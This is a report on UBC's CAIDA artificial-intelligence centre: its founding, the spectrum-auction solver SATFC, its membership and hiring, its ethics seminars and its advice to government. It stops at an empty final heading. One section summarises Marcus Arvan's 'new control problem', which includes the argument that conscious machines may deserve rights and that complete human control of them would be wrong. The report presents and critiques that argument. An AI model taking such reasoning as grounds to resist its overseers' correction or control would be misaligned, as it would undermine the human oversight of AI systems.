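# CAIDA, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Decision-making and Action at the University of British Columbia

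## How CAIDA began and what it was set up to study (2018 to 2019)

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence Decision-making and Action (CAIDA) is the main artificial intelligence (AI) research organisation of the University of British Columbia (UBC), a public university in Vancouver, Canada. CAIDA says it has over 100 professors, with their research associates, in 30 departments, schools and institutes. Members keep their posts in departments such as computer science or statistics, and continue to run laboratories there. Research from those laboratories counts as the members' own work rather than the centre's. The centre itself organises shared activities, such as its series of talks.

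CAIDA belongs to an older UBC body, the Institute for Computing, Information and Cognitive Systems (ICICS), through which over 160 faculty members collaborate. According to UBC Library's guide to ICICS's archived papers, *Institute for Computer, Information and Cognitive Systems fonds*, the departments of computer science, electrical and computer engineering, and mechanical engineering founded the institute in 1985 under another name to encourage research across departments, and it took its present name in November 2000.

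In 2017 the Canadian government set aside C$125 million over five years for a national AI strategy. According to *How Canada has emerged as a leader in artificial intelligence* (Smith, 2017), the money went to Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the new Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, coordinated the spending, which included money for the three institutes to hire 40 to 50 senior researchers. Quebec and Ontario added their own money for Montreal and Toronto. Vancouver got no institute, although UBC had employed AI researchers since the 1970s.

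CAIDA began in 2018. In an undated launch notice, ICICS described it as a network of over 50 professors whose subjects included the social, policy and ethical effects of AI. The earliest talk in CAIDA's *Videos*, a list of recorded events, took place on 26 September 2018, though that talk may predate the centre and have been added later. The centre was running by the end of 2018, since an item of 27 December in its *Latest News* describes Sara Mostafavi, an assistant professor of statistics, as "a CAIDA member".

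### The founding director

Alan Mackworth, the founding director, had by then spent more than four decades at UBC. UBC Computer Science's *Dr. Alan Mackworth recognized for his landmark contributions to AI* describes his degrees from Toronto, Harvard and Sussex, his post at UBC from 1974, and his research, which helped to establish constraint programming. A constraint problem consists of some unknowns, a list of permitted values for each, and rules about which values can go together. Making a timetable is one example. Airlines and trucking companies use software that incorporates Mackworth's ideas to schedule flights and deliveries.

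Mackworth also built what he considers the world's first soccer-playing robots, and is known as the founding father of RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition. The robots worked well on the laboratory's hardwood floor but failed on the carpet at a conference, or under different lights. No Canadian before him had led the field's main scholarly society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He also directed UBC's Laboratory for Computational Intelligence before CAIDA existed.

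### Why prediction is not enough

CAIDA's *AI Systems for Decision-Making*, an undated statement of its scientific focus, sets out the centre's founding idea. The centre's name appears in one place as "AIDA", so the text may be an early draft. Machine learning had made rapid progress in recognising speech and images. But the statement argues that AI would not be "solved" even if machine learning worked as well as it possibly could, because people want predictions in order to act on them, and a prediction does not settle what to do.

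Drilling for minerals is one of CAIDA's examples. A geologist with a good model of where the ore lies may still have to weigh future commodity prices, the cost of drilling rights and extraction, and the interests of the people affected. Two companies with the same map could reasonably drill in different places. CAIDA wanted to study this second step, deciding how to act on a model, and it classified the systems that help with it by how autonomous they are.

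At one end, AI systems support people who are making a single high-stakes decision themselves. Often nobody has made such a decision before, so there is little data to learn from. In a pilot study on storm water at Orchard Commons, a UBC building, experts and other interested parties used an AI system to state and refine their preferences, so that they could focus their discussion on the points where they really disagreed.

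Mixed-initiative systems share responsibility with a person for many quick decisions. For example, a program might recommend a treatment that a doctor or patient can refuse. CAIDA says such a program must justify its advice in terms its users understand, since otherwise they cannot tell when to overrule it. The program must also be certifiably fair, so that it does not accidentally favour one group of patients, and come with a guarantee against harmful mistakes. The requirements for a tutoring program are less strict. It should offer suggestions that a student can discuss and change, partly because it will sometimes misjudge the student.

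Autonomous systems, such as an autopilot or a device that adjusts a patient's medication by itself, are at the other end. Nobody is there to overrule each action, so CAIDA asks for provable safety properties, meaning engineers can demonstrate in advance that certain failures will not happen. Outsiders must also be able to audit the system. CAIDA does not explain in the statement how to meet these ambitious standards.

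CAIDA thought reinforcement learning was poorly suited to many of these problems. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a reward when they turn out well, and gradually learns to prefer the rewarded ones. A drone learning to fly this way would first crash repeatedly, and the resulting controller would be a "black box", hard to check for correctness or safety. CAIDA still included the method in its scope and hosted a talk on it by Ben Recht in May 2019.

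Reinforcement learning has since become central to training leading AI models. Developers use it to train language models to give answers people prefer and to get better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result. A failed attempt at a proof only uses computing time, so the objection about crashing drones has little force there. The objection about verification still applies, because nobody can yet prove that a large language model has the kind of safety properties CAIDA asks of an autopilot.

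### The broadcast spectrum auction

CAIDA's fullest example of a single high-stakes decision is an auction in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, bought airwaves from television stations and sold them to wireless companies. Congress authorised the auction in 2012, and it closed in April 2017, before CAIDA existed. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a UBC computer scientist who later became CAIDA's director, advised the FCC on the design with the Stanford economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal. Epstein (2017), in *Remarks of Gary M Epstein, Chair*, credited the FCC economist Evan Kwerel with proposing the basic idea in 2002.

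Wireless companies need the same large block of frequencies over a wide area. If every station owned its channel, any one of them could block the whole sale by demanding a huge price. Congress removed that power by promising each station coverage free of undue interference on some channel, not necessarily its present one. The FCC could then move a station that asked too much. This made the purchase a packing problem, because every station that stayed on the air had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with its neighbours.

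*Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, 2017) illustrates the problem with three stations, N, C and S, in a line from north to south. C interferes with both N and S, which are too far apart to interfere with each other. N and S use channel 4 and C uses channel 3. Suppose the regulator wants to empty channel 4. N and S can both move to channel 3, but only if C leaves it. The regulator must therefore buy out either C or both N and S, and should choose the option that loses less broadcast value.

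The regulator does not know those values, so it runs an auction with falling prices. At each step, a station either accepts the lower price for its licence or drops out for good and keeps broadcasting. Before lowering a station's price, the auction software checks that there would still be a channel for it if it dropped out. If there would not, the price freezes, and the regulator buys the licence at that price unless a later stage frees more channels.

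Suppose the licences are worth $5 million to N, $4 million to S and $7 million to C. The regulator should buy out C, because that removes $7 million of value, while buying out N and S removes $9 million. But if all three stations face the same falling price, C drops out first, at $7 million. N and S then no longer fit, so the regulator has to pay them $7 million each, or $14 million in total, for the worse result.

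The FCC's remedy was to offer higher prices to stations that reached more people and got in the way of more neighbours. Each station's price was proportional to

√(population reached × number of stations it might interfere with).

If this makes C's price one and a half times that of the others, N drops out first, when its price reaches $5 million and C's is $7.5 million. C then no longer fits, so the regulator buys it for $7.5 million. S later drops out and joins N on channel 3. The weights make the best outcome more likely but don't guarantee it. No falling-price auction of this type can always find the best outcome when buying one station is useful only if the regulator also buys another, as with N and S.

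It is easy to see what fits with three stations, but the real auction involved 2,993 stations in the United States and Canada, with perhaps 29 channels left for most of them. That allows up to 29^2993 assignments, a number more than 4,000 digits long, and about 2.7 million rules specified which pairs of assignments would clash. The task includes the classic problem of colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The task is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. The software had to solve such problems tens of thousands of times, with about a minute for each.

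### How the solver worked

The UBC team's answer was a program called SATFC. *The Broadcaster-Repacking Problem* (2016), a paper by outside researchers, names it as the solver the FCC was using.

Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2018), in *Deep Optimization For Spectrum Repacking*, explain how they built it. They first translated the packing question into logic, using a true-or-false statement for each pair of station and channel, such as "N is on channel 3". The rules require every station to have a channel and forbid two statements from both being true if that would mean interference. With all the stations included, this came to 73,187 statements and about 2.9 million rules. Programs called SAT solvers look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies every rule.

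Ready-made SAT solvers were too slow. The team turned promising design choices into 191 adjustable settings and had another program search for good combinations, rather than trying to perfect one solver by hand. The program used problems from the FCC's simulated auctions as training data, and tried some combinations at random and others that a learned model predicted would do well. In each of eight rounds, it looked for the solver that would add most to those it had already chosen. The finished SATFC ran all eight side by side.

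Several of the settings exploited the way the auction worked. Each new question added one station to a set that already fitted, so the solver could begin by moving only the new station and its neighbours. It could also rule out any channel that clashed with every option open to a neighbour, a technique called arc consistency from Mackworth's field of constraint satisfaction. It also reused earlier answers, because any smaller set drawn from a set that fits will also fit, and adding stations to a set that does not fit will not help.

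On 10,000 of the harder problems from simulated auctions, SATFC solved 96% within a minute, while the best ready-made solver solved 80%. When SATFC ran out of time, the auction was designed to treat the answer as "does not fit" and freeze the station's price. The FCC might then pay more than necessary, but it could never promise a station a channel that did not exist. CAIDA classes the auction as decision support, although this part ran without a person approving each step.

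### What the auction raised

The FCC first tried to clear 21 channels. The stations asked for $86.4 billion and the wireless companies offered $23.5 billion, so the FCC lowered its target. The fourth stage, with 14 channels, succeeded. The sale raised $19.8 billion, as Epstein reported, of which just over $10 billion went to 175 stations. The FCC set aside $1.75 billion for the cost of moving stations, and more than $7 billion went to reducing the federal deficit. Another 957 stations had to change channels. Most of the stations that sold their channels outright planned to stay on the air by sharing a channel with another broadcaster.

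CAIDA calls the auction "a great success". It is harder to tell how much the solver contributed, because the auction ran only once and the comparisons come from simulations by its own designers. In the national simulations of Newman and colleagues, a simple checker that never rearranged the stations already placed made the purchase about 3.6 times as expensive. The solver's advantage over a good ready-made one was smaller. In a later review, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues estimated that using the best ready-made solver available could have raised both the payments and the value lost by more than 20%. They were less satisfied with the way the FCC had lowered its target stage by stage, which raised average payments by 4% to 50%, depending on the assumptions, compared with an auction that started from the right target. They proposed a simpler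 procedure that came close to the ideal without knowing the target in advance.

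## Leadership, members and hiring (2019 to 2026)

Kevin Leyton-Brown, one of the designers of the spectrum auction, had taken over from Mackworth as director by 17 November 2020, when CAIDA's news item *Dr. Kevin Leyton-Brown* (2020) described him as director. He still held the post in July 2026.

Leyton-Brown studied at McMaster University and at Stanford, where he finished his doctorate in 2003. He applies machine learning to electronic markets and to heuristic algorithms, which rely on rules of thumb because an exact method would take too long. According to UBC Computer Science's *Biography*, he helped design a market that connected Ugandan farmers with buyers for their surplus crops. His software includes SATzilla, which combines several SAT solvers, and AutoWEKA, which picks a type of machine-learning model for a task and tunes its settings. SATFC, the auction's solver, was built using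 a similar approach.

He has become more interested in large language models, especially as parts of AI agents, and believes there is a moral obligation to use AI to help underserved communities. He holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a federally funded research post, through Amii in Edmonton. In 2026 he won the Allen Newell Award, given jointly by the Association for Computing Machinery and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, for "fundamental contributions to artificial intelligence and machine learning". He advises four companies, including the language-model developer AI21, and has co-founded two others.

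### The committees

CAIDA's *Contact Us* page listed Leonid Sigal and Michiel van de Panne as Leyton-Brown's deputies in July 2026. Sigal works on computer vision, and van de Panne on computer animation and robotics. The steering committee's three members were Purang Abolmaesumi, who analyses medical images; Cristina Conati, who works on explainable AI and user interfaces; and Frank Wood, who works on probabilistic programming. Abolmaesumi belongs to electrical and computer engineering, and the other five people, including Leyton-Brown, are computer scientists.

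The ten-person executive committee is more varied. Its three computer scientists are Mackworth, Sigal and Alla Sheffer. The other seven members each come from a different department or school: statistics, information studies, chemical engineering, electrical engineering, radiology, philosophy and psychology. The philosopher is Christopher Mole, and the psychologist is Azim Shariff, who studies the ethics of AI. CAIDA does not explain how the two committees divide their work. The only other person it lists is a research coordinator, so the centre seems to have very few staff of its own.

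### How many members, and who they are

CAIDA had over 50 professors at its launch. An undated UBC page for graduate students later put the number at 83, in 24 departments, schools and institutes. By August 2021 the centre had passed 100 professors in 27 units. Its home page still gave those figures in January 2026, although CAIDA's *Academic experts and industry leaders gather to discuss AI's potential* (2025) had put the membership at 144 a month earlier. In August 2026 the home page listed 30 units but still "over 100 professors", while the centre's roster listed 152 current members.

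Any UBC professor who works on AI can ask to join CAIDA by emailing the research coordinator, so some of the growth in membership probably came from professors already at the university rather than from new hires.

CAIDA's August 2026 roster, *Researchers Focused on Fundamental Methods in AI*, begins with 38 people who mainly develop AI methods and tend to publish at the field's leading conferences. Of these, 23 are in computer science, six in statistics, four in mathematics, and the remaining five in electrical engineering, earth sciences and information studies.

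The other 114 members work in a much wider range of fields. Jason Hein, a chemist, works on laboratories that run experiments by themselves. Kaitlyn Gaynor, a zoologist, uses computer vision to monitor wildlife, and Teresa Tsang, a cardiologist, applies AI to ultrasound images of the heart. Ilija Miskovic works on AI for geology and mining. UBC's business school has 11 members and its school of economics ten, several of whom study market design. The members also include two sociologists; Benjamin Perrin, a law professor who studies AI in policing; and Patrick Parra Pennefather, a professor of theatre and film who lists "Responsible AI" as an interest.

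CAIDA lists another 14 people as emeritus members. The term seems to cover both retirees and people who left UBC for other reasons, since the list includes Sara Mostafavi, who was an assistant professor in 2018.

### How many work on safety or ethics

Twenty-four of the 152 current members, about one in six, list an interest in safety, trustworthiness, responsibility, ethics, fairness, bias, privacy, explanation or governance. Eight of the 24 are methods researchers. Xiaoxiao Li and Souradeep Dutta, both in electrical engineering, list trustworthy AI. Ed Knorr, a computer scientist, lists privacy, ethics and algorithmic bias, and Perrin lists AI governance. Nobody lists alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

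A stricter or looser reading of the entries would change the total slightly. It includes Margo Seltzer, who works on models simple enough for people to interpret, and Leanne Currie, a nursing professor interested in patient safety. It excludes a business professor interested in corporate governance and two members who mention only security.

The entries are also short, and five current members have none. One of the five is the computer scientist Alan Hu, whose subjects, as listed by UBC, include security and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification). Formal verification is close to what CAIDA asked for in autopilots, but the count leaves it out. A researcher can also work on alignment without using the word. So the figure of 24 is a rough guide to how members describe their fields, and is weak evidence of how much safety research they do or how good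 it is.

### The AIM-SI hiring programme

CAIDA has helped bring in money for new posts, although it cannot appoint professors to its members' departments. In August 2021 it won a grant for Artificial Intelligence Methods for Scientific Impact (AIM-SI), a group organised within the centre and directed by Leyton-Brown. According to UBC Computer Science's *$23M investment at UBC to fuel research and teaching in AI*, the university planned to spend C$23 million and hire five assistant professors over two years: two in computer science, two in statistics and one in mathematics. They would join 14 professors already at UBC.

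The main reason was demand from students, who wanted more AI courses, and from scientists in other fields, who wanted AI researchers to work with. UBC also hoped to produce more graduates for Vancouver's technology companies and to make its AI faculty more diverse. The stated aims did not include safety. CAIDA also said that UBC's strength in AI methods had been in a "steady state" for fifteen years while leading universities elsewhere expanded quickly.

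UBC ended up hiring six people.

| Professor | Department | Started | Main interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoff Pleiss | Statistics | 2023 | Deep learning and probabilistic models |
| Ahmet Alacaoglu | Mathematics | 2024 | Optimisation algorithms for machine learning |
| Peter West | Computer science | 2025 | Large language models and the limits of AI |
| Peter Yichen Chen | Computer science | 2025 | AI for science, robotics |
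| Saifuddin Syed | Statistics | 2025 | Statistical methods based on random sampling |
| Serena Wang | Computer science | Due in 2026 | AI and society, evaluation of AI systems |

The computer science department paid for Chen's post, so the programme funded the five posts it had promised. Filling them took longer than planned. Only Pleiss had started by the end of 2023, and UBC Computer Science's *CIFAR selects 3 UBC professors as new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (2026) still described Wang as "incoming" in May 2026. Wang is the only one of the six who names one of the safety or ethics interests counted above.

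Alacaoglu's work is a good example of what the programme means by methods. Training a neural network is an optimisation problem in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Alacaoglu designs fast algorithms for such problems and tries to prove how they will behave. In CAIDA's *Introducing Dr. Ahmet Alacaoglu* (2025), he says there are still "many mysteries" about how these algorithms behave when they train neural networks. His results could be useful in any science that uses machine learning, which is why UBC wanted methods researchers who were interested in working with other departments.

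### More federal research chairs

The number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs at UBC rose from six in August 2021 to 14 in August 2025. A UBC professor can hold a chair by joining one of the three national institutes in other cities. CAIDA reported that in an early group of four UBC computer scientists, Leyton-Brown and Mark Schmidt joined Amii, Wood joined Mila and Sigal joined the Vector Institute.

AIM-SI can explain only part of the rise. Wang did not yet have a chair in August 2025, so the programme's other five hires can account for at most five of the eight additional chairs. At least three must have gone to other professors.

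In May 2026 CIFAR gave chairs to three more UBC computer scientists, all affiliated with Amii. Hila Gonen studies how to make language models more reliable and how well they serve speakers of different languages. Mathias Lécuyer develops ways to protect privacy, resist attacks and audit AI systems. Wang studies AI's long-term effects on society and how people evaluate AI systems. All three are among the 24 members with a stated interest in safety or ethics, so this round favoured those subjects much more than AIM-SI did. CIFAR also renewed the chairs of Danica Sutherland and Jeff Clune. UBC now has 17 chairs if everyone else kept theirs.

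### Seminars, lunches and showcases

As a body, CAIDA mainly brings these people together. It runs three seminar series, on the fundamentals of AI, its applications and its ethics. According to CAIDA's *Events*, whose latest entry dates from February 2024, the series had attracted more than 2,000 attendees since September 2019. That total may include many visits by the same people. Over 700 people registered for the centre's first large public event, a showcase of AI in British Columbia in November 2020, and almost 200 for an open house in 2021. CAIDA has also organised job fairs and outreach days for companies.

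CAIDA's *Past Events* lists ten events between December 2024 and June 2025. Four were monthly members-only lunches where professors from different departments could meet and perhaps start a project together. Another four were talks in the centre's own series. In one, Ori Plonsky, of the Technion in Israel, discussed combining machine learning with theories of human behaviour to predict how people choose when the outcome is uncertain. No existing model does this consistently, even for simple choices, which is a problem for any system meant to support human decisions.

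The statistics department hosted the ninth event, a lecture by a Google DeepMind researcher. The last event was "Is Machine Learning Suitable for Your Projects?", a free, all-day AIM-SI workshop for science professors and postdoctoral researchers. It served the programme's aim of helping other scientists to use AI.

### Links with industry

CAIDA's news pages also cover events that other organizations ran. In November 2025, the computer science departments of UBC and nearby Simon Fraser University (SFU) hosted about 40 academics and business people in downtown Vancouver for an evening discussion of what local companies needed from AI researchers.

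The two departments followed this with a much larger meeting, the BC AI Research-to-Adoption Summit, on 7 May 2026. According to UBC Computer Science's *Inaugural BC AI Research-to-Adoption Summit a major step forward* (2026), nearly 250 people from universities, companies and government attended. The industry talks covered topics including farming, cancer surveillance and video games. Vered Shwartz, a CAIDA member, presented research on language models for legal software, and Schmidt spoke about the algorithms that train machine-learning models.

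At the BC AI Research-to-Adoption Summit (2026), CAIDA leader Leyton-Brown spoke on the opening panel and chaired the closing one, and fellow leader Sigal chaired a session in which companies described their use of AI. Leyton-Brown argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike a specialised field such as rocket science, and that researchers therefore have to help many different Canadian industries apply it. But the programme listed him as a UBC professor and CIFAR chair, without mentioning his post at CAIDA. The summit is better evidence of what CAIDA's members and their departments do than of what the centre does.

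The panels agreed that British Columbia had strong researchers and a technology sector that was already applying AI. They thought universities and companies should work together more closely, with more government support. One panel consisted of people from funding bodies, including Alejandro Adem, president of the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, a federal agency that funds university research.

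### Who pays for the centre

CAIDA names seven sponsors on its home page. Five are parts of UBC: ICICS, the faculties of science and applied science, and the departments of computer science and electrical and computer engineering. The two outside sponsors are Microsoft and the Pacific Institute for Mathematical Sciences. CAIDA does not say how much each sponsor gives or what the money pays for, and its pages on governance, events and news contain no budget or annual report. UBC announced the C$23 million for AIM-SI as funding to expand the faculty, so the figure does not show what the centre costs to run.

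## Ethics, trust and advice to government (2019 to 2026)

Outside funders have also paid CAIDA members to study how people should use AI. In April 2019 Cristina Conati, now on the centre's steering committee, won about $40,000 to run an international workshop on trust in AI systems. The money came from a scheme that CIFAR had set up with the French and British research agencies CNRS and UKRI. After a three-month review, the three funders chose eight workshops and offered each up to C$50,000 (CIFAR, 2019). Other workshops were on future conflicts in the Arctic and the practice of medicine.

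CAIDA's *Cristina Conati awarded funding from the CIFAR AI and Society Initiative* (2019) names Conati's partners as Elisabeth André of Augsburg University, Kaska Porayska-Pomsta of University College London and Judy Kay of the University of Sydney. They planned to study how trust depends on the user and the system's purpose. They wanted systems that help people see when to accept a suggestion and when the system has reached its limits, which is different from getting people to trust AI more. CAIDA considers a doctor's power to refuse a program's advice essential in mixed-initiative systems, but that power is of little use if the doctor accepts every suggestion.

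The funders expected each workshop to take place by June 2020 and produce a non-technical publication for policymakers and the public. CAIDA reported no outcome in its news up to October 2019. That month it announced that Conati would speak at the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, held under the auspices of the French government.

### The AI and Ethics seminars

The centre itself has contributed to these debates mostly through its AI and Ethics seminars. The first talk clearly about ethics in CAIDA's list of recordings is "Banning Face Surveillance", which the philosopher Evan Selinger gave in September 2019. Selinger supports a complete ban on facial recognition, partly because he doubts that people can give meaningful consent to it.

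The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu spoke on "moral machines" in February 2020. A week later Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave a talk on human-centred AI. Shneiderman argues that designers can increase automation and human control together. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture. His view usefully corrects CAIDA's single scale from decision support to autonomy. In December 2020 two psychologists and a philosopher discussed the dangers of social media.

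The busiest year was 2021, with four recorded events on ethics. In May, the developers of Hua Ki'i presented their prototype app, which recognises objects in photographs and names them in Hawaiian, as an example of AI built around an Indigenous community's needs. Marcus Arvan spoke in September on the control of moral machines. In October, the philosopher of technology Philip Nickel spoke on trust and discretion. He has argued that doctors who trust a medical AI give it discretion over some question, which is a stronger commitment than expecting it to be accurate. A panel on algorithmic bias followed in November.

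CAIDA announced a JEDI initiative the next month, according to its *Notable Stories from 2021*. JEDI usually stands for justice, equity, diversity and inclusion.

In March 2022 the philosopher Jonathan Herington gave a talk titled "Can We Save Affective Computing?" Affective computing is the attempt to build machines that detect or respond to emotions. His was the only recorded talk in 2022 with an obviously ethical subject. There were none in 2023, when the closest was a talk on incentives and ranking by Serena Wang, whom UBC later hired.

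CAIDA posted fewer recordings of ethics talks after 2021, but it also posted far fewer recordings of any kind. Ethics accounted for four of 22 recordings in 2021, one of six in 2022 and none of six in 2023. With numbers this small, a year without an ethics talk could easily be chance, so the recordings are weak evidence that CAIDA lost interest in ethics. CAIDA lists 17 speakers for 2024 and 2025 without the titles of their talks, and it does not record every event. The ten events between December 2024 and June 2025 are better evidence of a decline, because CAIDA labelled none of them "AI & Ethics". It labelled two talks on AI in education as applications.

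### Arvan's new control problem

Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, gave the talk closest to AI safety. The control problem is the question of how people can keep control of AI that might otherwise threaten humanity. Arvan thinks every way of building a machine that acts morally creates its own version of this problem and of the alignment problem.

According to CAIDA's *Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (2021), he compared machines that follow moral rules without understanding them with sentient machines that understand morality as people do. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) divided the possibilities into three.

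"Inhuman" agents would carry out moral rules without anything like human understanding. Arvan expects them to behave inhumanely, with potentially catastrophic results. One difficulty is that moral rules contain words such as "harm", which people interpret differently from case to case. A machine that interprets such a word too rigidly may do something terrible while obeying the rule, and one with more freedom to interpret it may settle on a meaning nobody intended.

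"Better-human" agents would understand morality somewhat as people do, but without some of our faults. Arvan worries that removing one fault can make another worse. If engineers removed a machine's favouritism towards its friends but left it overconfident, it might impose a mistaken idea of the common good on everyone, with no personal loyalties to restrain it.

"Human-like" agents would share our moral psychology, so they would probably repeat our moral failures. They might also be conscious and have interests. In that case, Arvan argues, they would deserve rights and freedoms similar to ours, and it would be wrong for people to control them completely. His "new control problem" is how much control people and these machines should have over each other. A solution would require what the philosophers David Hume and John Rawls called the circumstances of justice, which include a rough equality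 of power. Arvan doubts that people could maintain this equality with machines that might become far more capable than humans. He concludes that nobody knows how to solve the problems raised by any of the three designs, and that these problems may have no solution.

The argument about rights depends on consciousness. A machine might be able to imitate human moral judgement without experiencing anything, and it would then inherit our mistakes without having a claim to freedom. Large language models make the argument about rigid rules look weaker than it did in 2021. They learn from human writing how people use a word like "harm", and they usually apply it sensibly in ordinary cases. But a powerful system could do the most damage in unusual cases, and its good behaviour in ordinary cases doesn't tell us much about how it would behave in those.

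Arvan's three options also leave out systems that make no moral decisions. The solver in the spectrum auction only had to check whether television stations would fit, and a person using a decision-support system still makes the choice. Arvan's argument does not apply to such systems, but this exception becomes less useful as people delegate more to AI agents. Arvan's strongest point is that making a machine more like a person would not necessarily make it safer.

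### The Moral Machine experiment

Azim Shariff, the psychologist on CAIDA's executive committee, helped to survey the public about machine morality. *The Moral Machine experiment*, which he wrote with Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in 2018. The experiment ran on a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so it is Shariff's own research rather than CAIDA's.

Visitors to the site saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. They had to choose whether it should stay on course or swerve, and somebody would die either way. The researchers varied the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status. They also varied whether the victims were people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

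The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The visitors chose to take part and were not a representative sample of any country.

They also could not say that a victim's age or status should not matter. When Bigman and Gray (2020) offered people that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, most wanted cars to treat human lives equally. Some of the original preferences may therefore result from the forced choice.

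A more basic objection is that a popular choice can still be wrong. In 2017 a German government ethics commission had ruled out choosing between victims by personal features such as age or sex, whatever the public preferred. Awad and colleagues did not think that governments should simply adopt the majority's view, but they replied that rules for self-driving cars would be useless if people disliked them so much that they refused to use the cars. A government that gave children no priority should therefore expect anger when a child died, and be ready to explain its decision. Their reply is a good reason to find out what the public thinks, but it does not show that the public is right.

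### Advising policymakers

Leyton-Brown co-chairs a programme in which researchers advise Canadian officials directly. CIFAR's *AI Insights for Policymakers* describes a group of 12 experts, including the chairs, that CIFAR runs with Mila, the Montreal institute. The other chair, Alissa Centivany of Western University, works on technology policy, law and ethics. According to Mila's *AI Insights for Policymakers*, two of the other experts, Frank Rudzicz and Jinqiu Yang, work on AI safety.

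The programme's main service is free "office hours", in which officials from any level of government can bring the experts a problem. Brooks (2025) described the sessions as quarterly in *New program provides expert AI advice for policymakers*. The experts met officials in Ottawa in October 2025, and CIFAR scheduled further sessions online in March 2026 and in Montreal that June.

Officials can also bring a draft policy for the experts to test. Leyton-Brown calls this "policy red-teaming", after the term for deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses. A draft law might, for example, require something that no current AI system can do, and it is better to learn this before the law passes. The programme has also surveyed policymakers about AI's risks and capabilities to find out where they need help (CIFAR, 2024).

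The programme has good access to government. Its advisory committee includes Mark Schaan, the senior federal official for AI in the office that supports the Cabinet. But CIFAR and Mila do not say which drafts the experts have tested or whether any of those drafts changed, so the programme's influence is hard to judge. CIFAR lists Leyton-Brown as a UBC professor and research chair, without mentioning CAIDA.

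### The case for faster adoption

Leyton-Brown's own policy proposals mainly aim to get Canadian organisations to use AI. *AI Is Not Rocket Science* (Leyton-Brown, Heeren and colleagues, 2025) sets them out for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian economic policy think tank. Its seven contributors are all UBC computer scientists and include CAIDA's director and both of his deputies.

They start from a gap between AI research and business use of AI. Canada ranked second in the world for its number of leading AI researchers in 2024, but only 20th among OECD countries for business use of AI. The business ranking relies on 2021 data, from before ChatGPT appeared, so it is weak evidence about how Canadian companies have responded to language models.

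Their explanation is that AI researchers specialise in methods, while companies look for someone who knows their industry. They imagine a Vancouver start-up that handles mental-health records. Few AI researchers work on health, and those who do may study cancer or drug development. The right adviser may be a language-model researcher who has never mentioned medicine, but the start-up cannot easily know this. Existing grants often pay for research projects lasting a year or more, while the company may need only a few hours of advice.

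Leyton-Brown and colleagues make four proposals:

- A "concierge service" would match companies with researchers. They name CAIDA as one of several bodies that could employ the staff.
- Researchers would give companies a few hours of free advice and earn scholarships for their students in return. Eight hours might pay for one student for a semester, so an hour a week would support two graduate students all year.
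- Grants would go to "research trios" of an AI expert, an academic who knows the field in question, and an industry partner.
- Universities would teach far more AI, from introductory courses for every student to full degrees. UBC was asking the province to approve what it said would be Canada's first bachelor of science in AI.

CAIDA would have to hire staff to run the matchmaking service. But the service would give the centre a practical job that individual professors do badly, since few are good at cold-calling companies.

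The best evidence for the plan comes from UBC's Data Science Institute, which pays postdoctoral researchers to connect data scientists with experts in other fields and with companies. Over a decade, that programme brought in almost four times its cost in outside research funding. This suggests that the partnerships attract funding, but not that they make companies more productive. The scholarships would also benefit professors like those who wrote the proposal, who acknowledge that AI researchers struggle to pay for their students.

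The proposals barely address the risks of faster adoption. Leyton-Brown and colleagues expect ethics training to become "essential" in AI degrees, but they suggest no new rules for companies that build or use AI. A concierge service could warn companies about unsuitable systems as well as recommend good ones, but they do not list this among its duties.

### Whether to regulate

Canada had little AI law for such a service to explain. Bill C-27, a federal bill that would have regulated AI, died in January 2025, and McGill University's *Experts* (2026) noted in February 2026 that Canada still had no binding federal rules. The government's advisers disagreed about what to do next. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI task force is split* that industry groups wanted light regulation while academics wanted immediate legislation.

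The issue became urgent that month after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had suspended the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier without alerting the Canadian authorities. The government summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa, and UBC News gave journalists a list of professors who could comment, *UBC experts on AI safety and regulation*. In it, Alan Mackworth, CAIDA's founding director, offered to discuss AI safety, regulation and ethics. Leyton-Brown's subjects included AI adoption, the economy and AI's risks to democracy. Vered Shwartz, another CAIDA member, offered to explain the technical limits of content moderation.

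The difference between the two directors was clearer in June, when the government published its national AI strategy. In UBC News' *UBC experts on the federal government's AI strategy* (2026), Mackworth again listed safety and regulation, while Leyton-Brown listed education, adoption and the economy. In September, UBC News published *UBC experts on AI safety and regulation* (2026) in response to a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could threaten all human life. Leyton-Brown was also on that list, but his subjects were adoption, the economy and predicting human behaviour. These lists show what each man wants to talk about, but they are not evidence that Leyton-Brown opposes regulation. His work for the policymakers' programme could help a government write better rules.

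Mackworth discussed regulation at greater length in a 2026 interview with UBC Science's magazine. According to UBC Computer Science's *Can Canada constrain AI?*, he covered the challenges of regulating AI, whether age-based bans make sense, and how chatbots are trained to flag people who may do harm. All three were being debated in Canada, where in June the government had introduced Bill C-34, which would bar children under 16 from having social media accounts.

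An opinion piece in The Tyee (2026) complained that the age limit would not cover AI chatbots. It accused the government of repeating its social media mistakes to attract AI investment. However, Burns (2026), in *Should we ban kids from AI chatbots?*, described a growing number of researchers and civil liberties advocates who think blunt bans are ineffective and may cause harm.

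## Members' research on safer AI systems (2024 to 2026)

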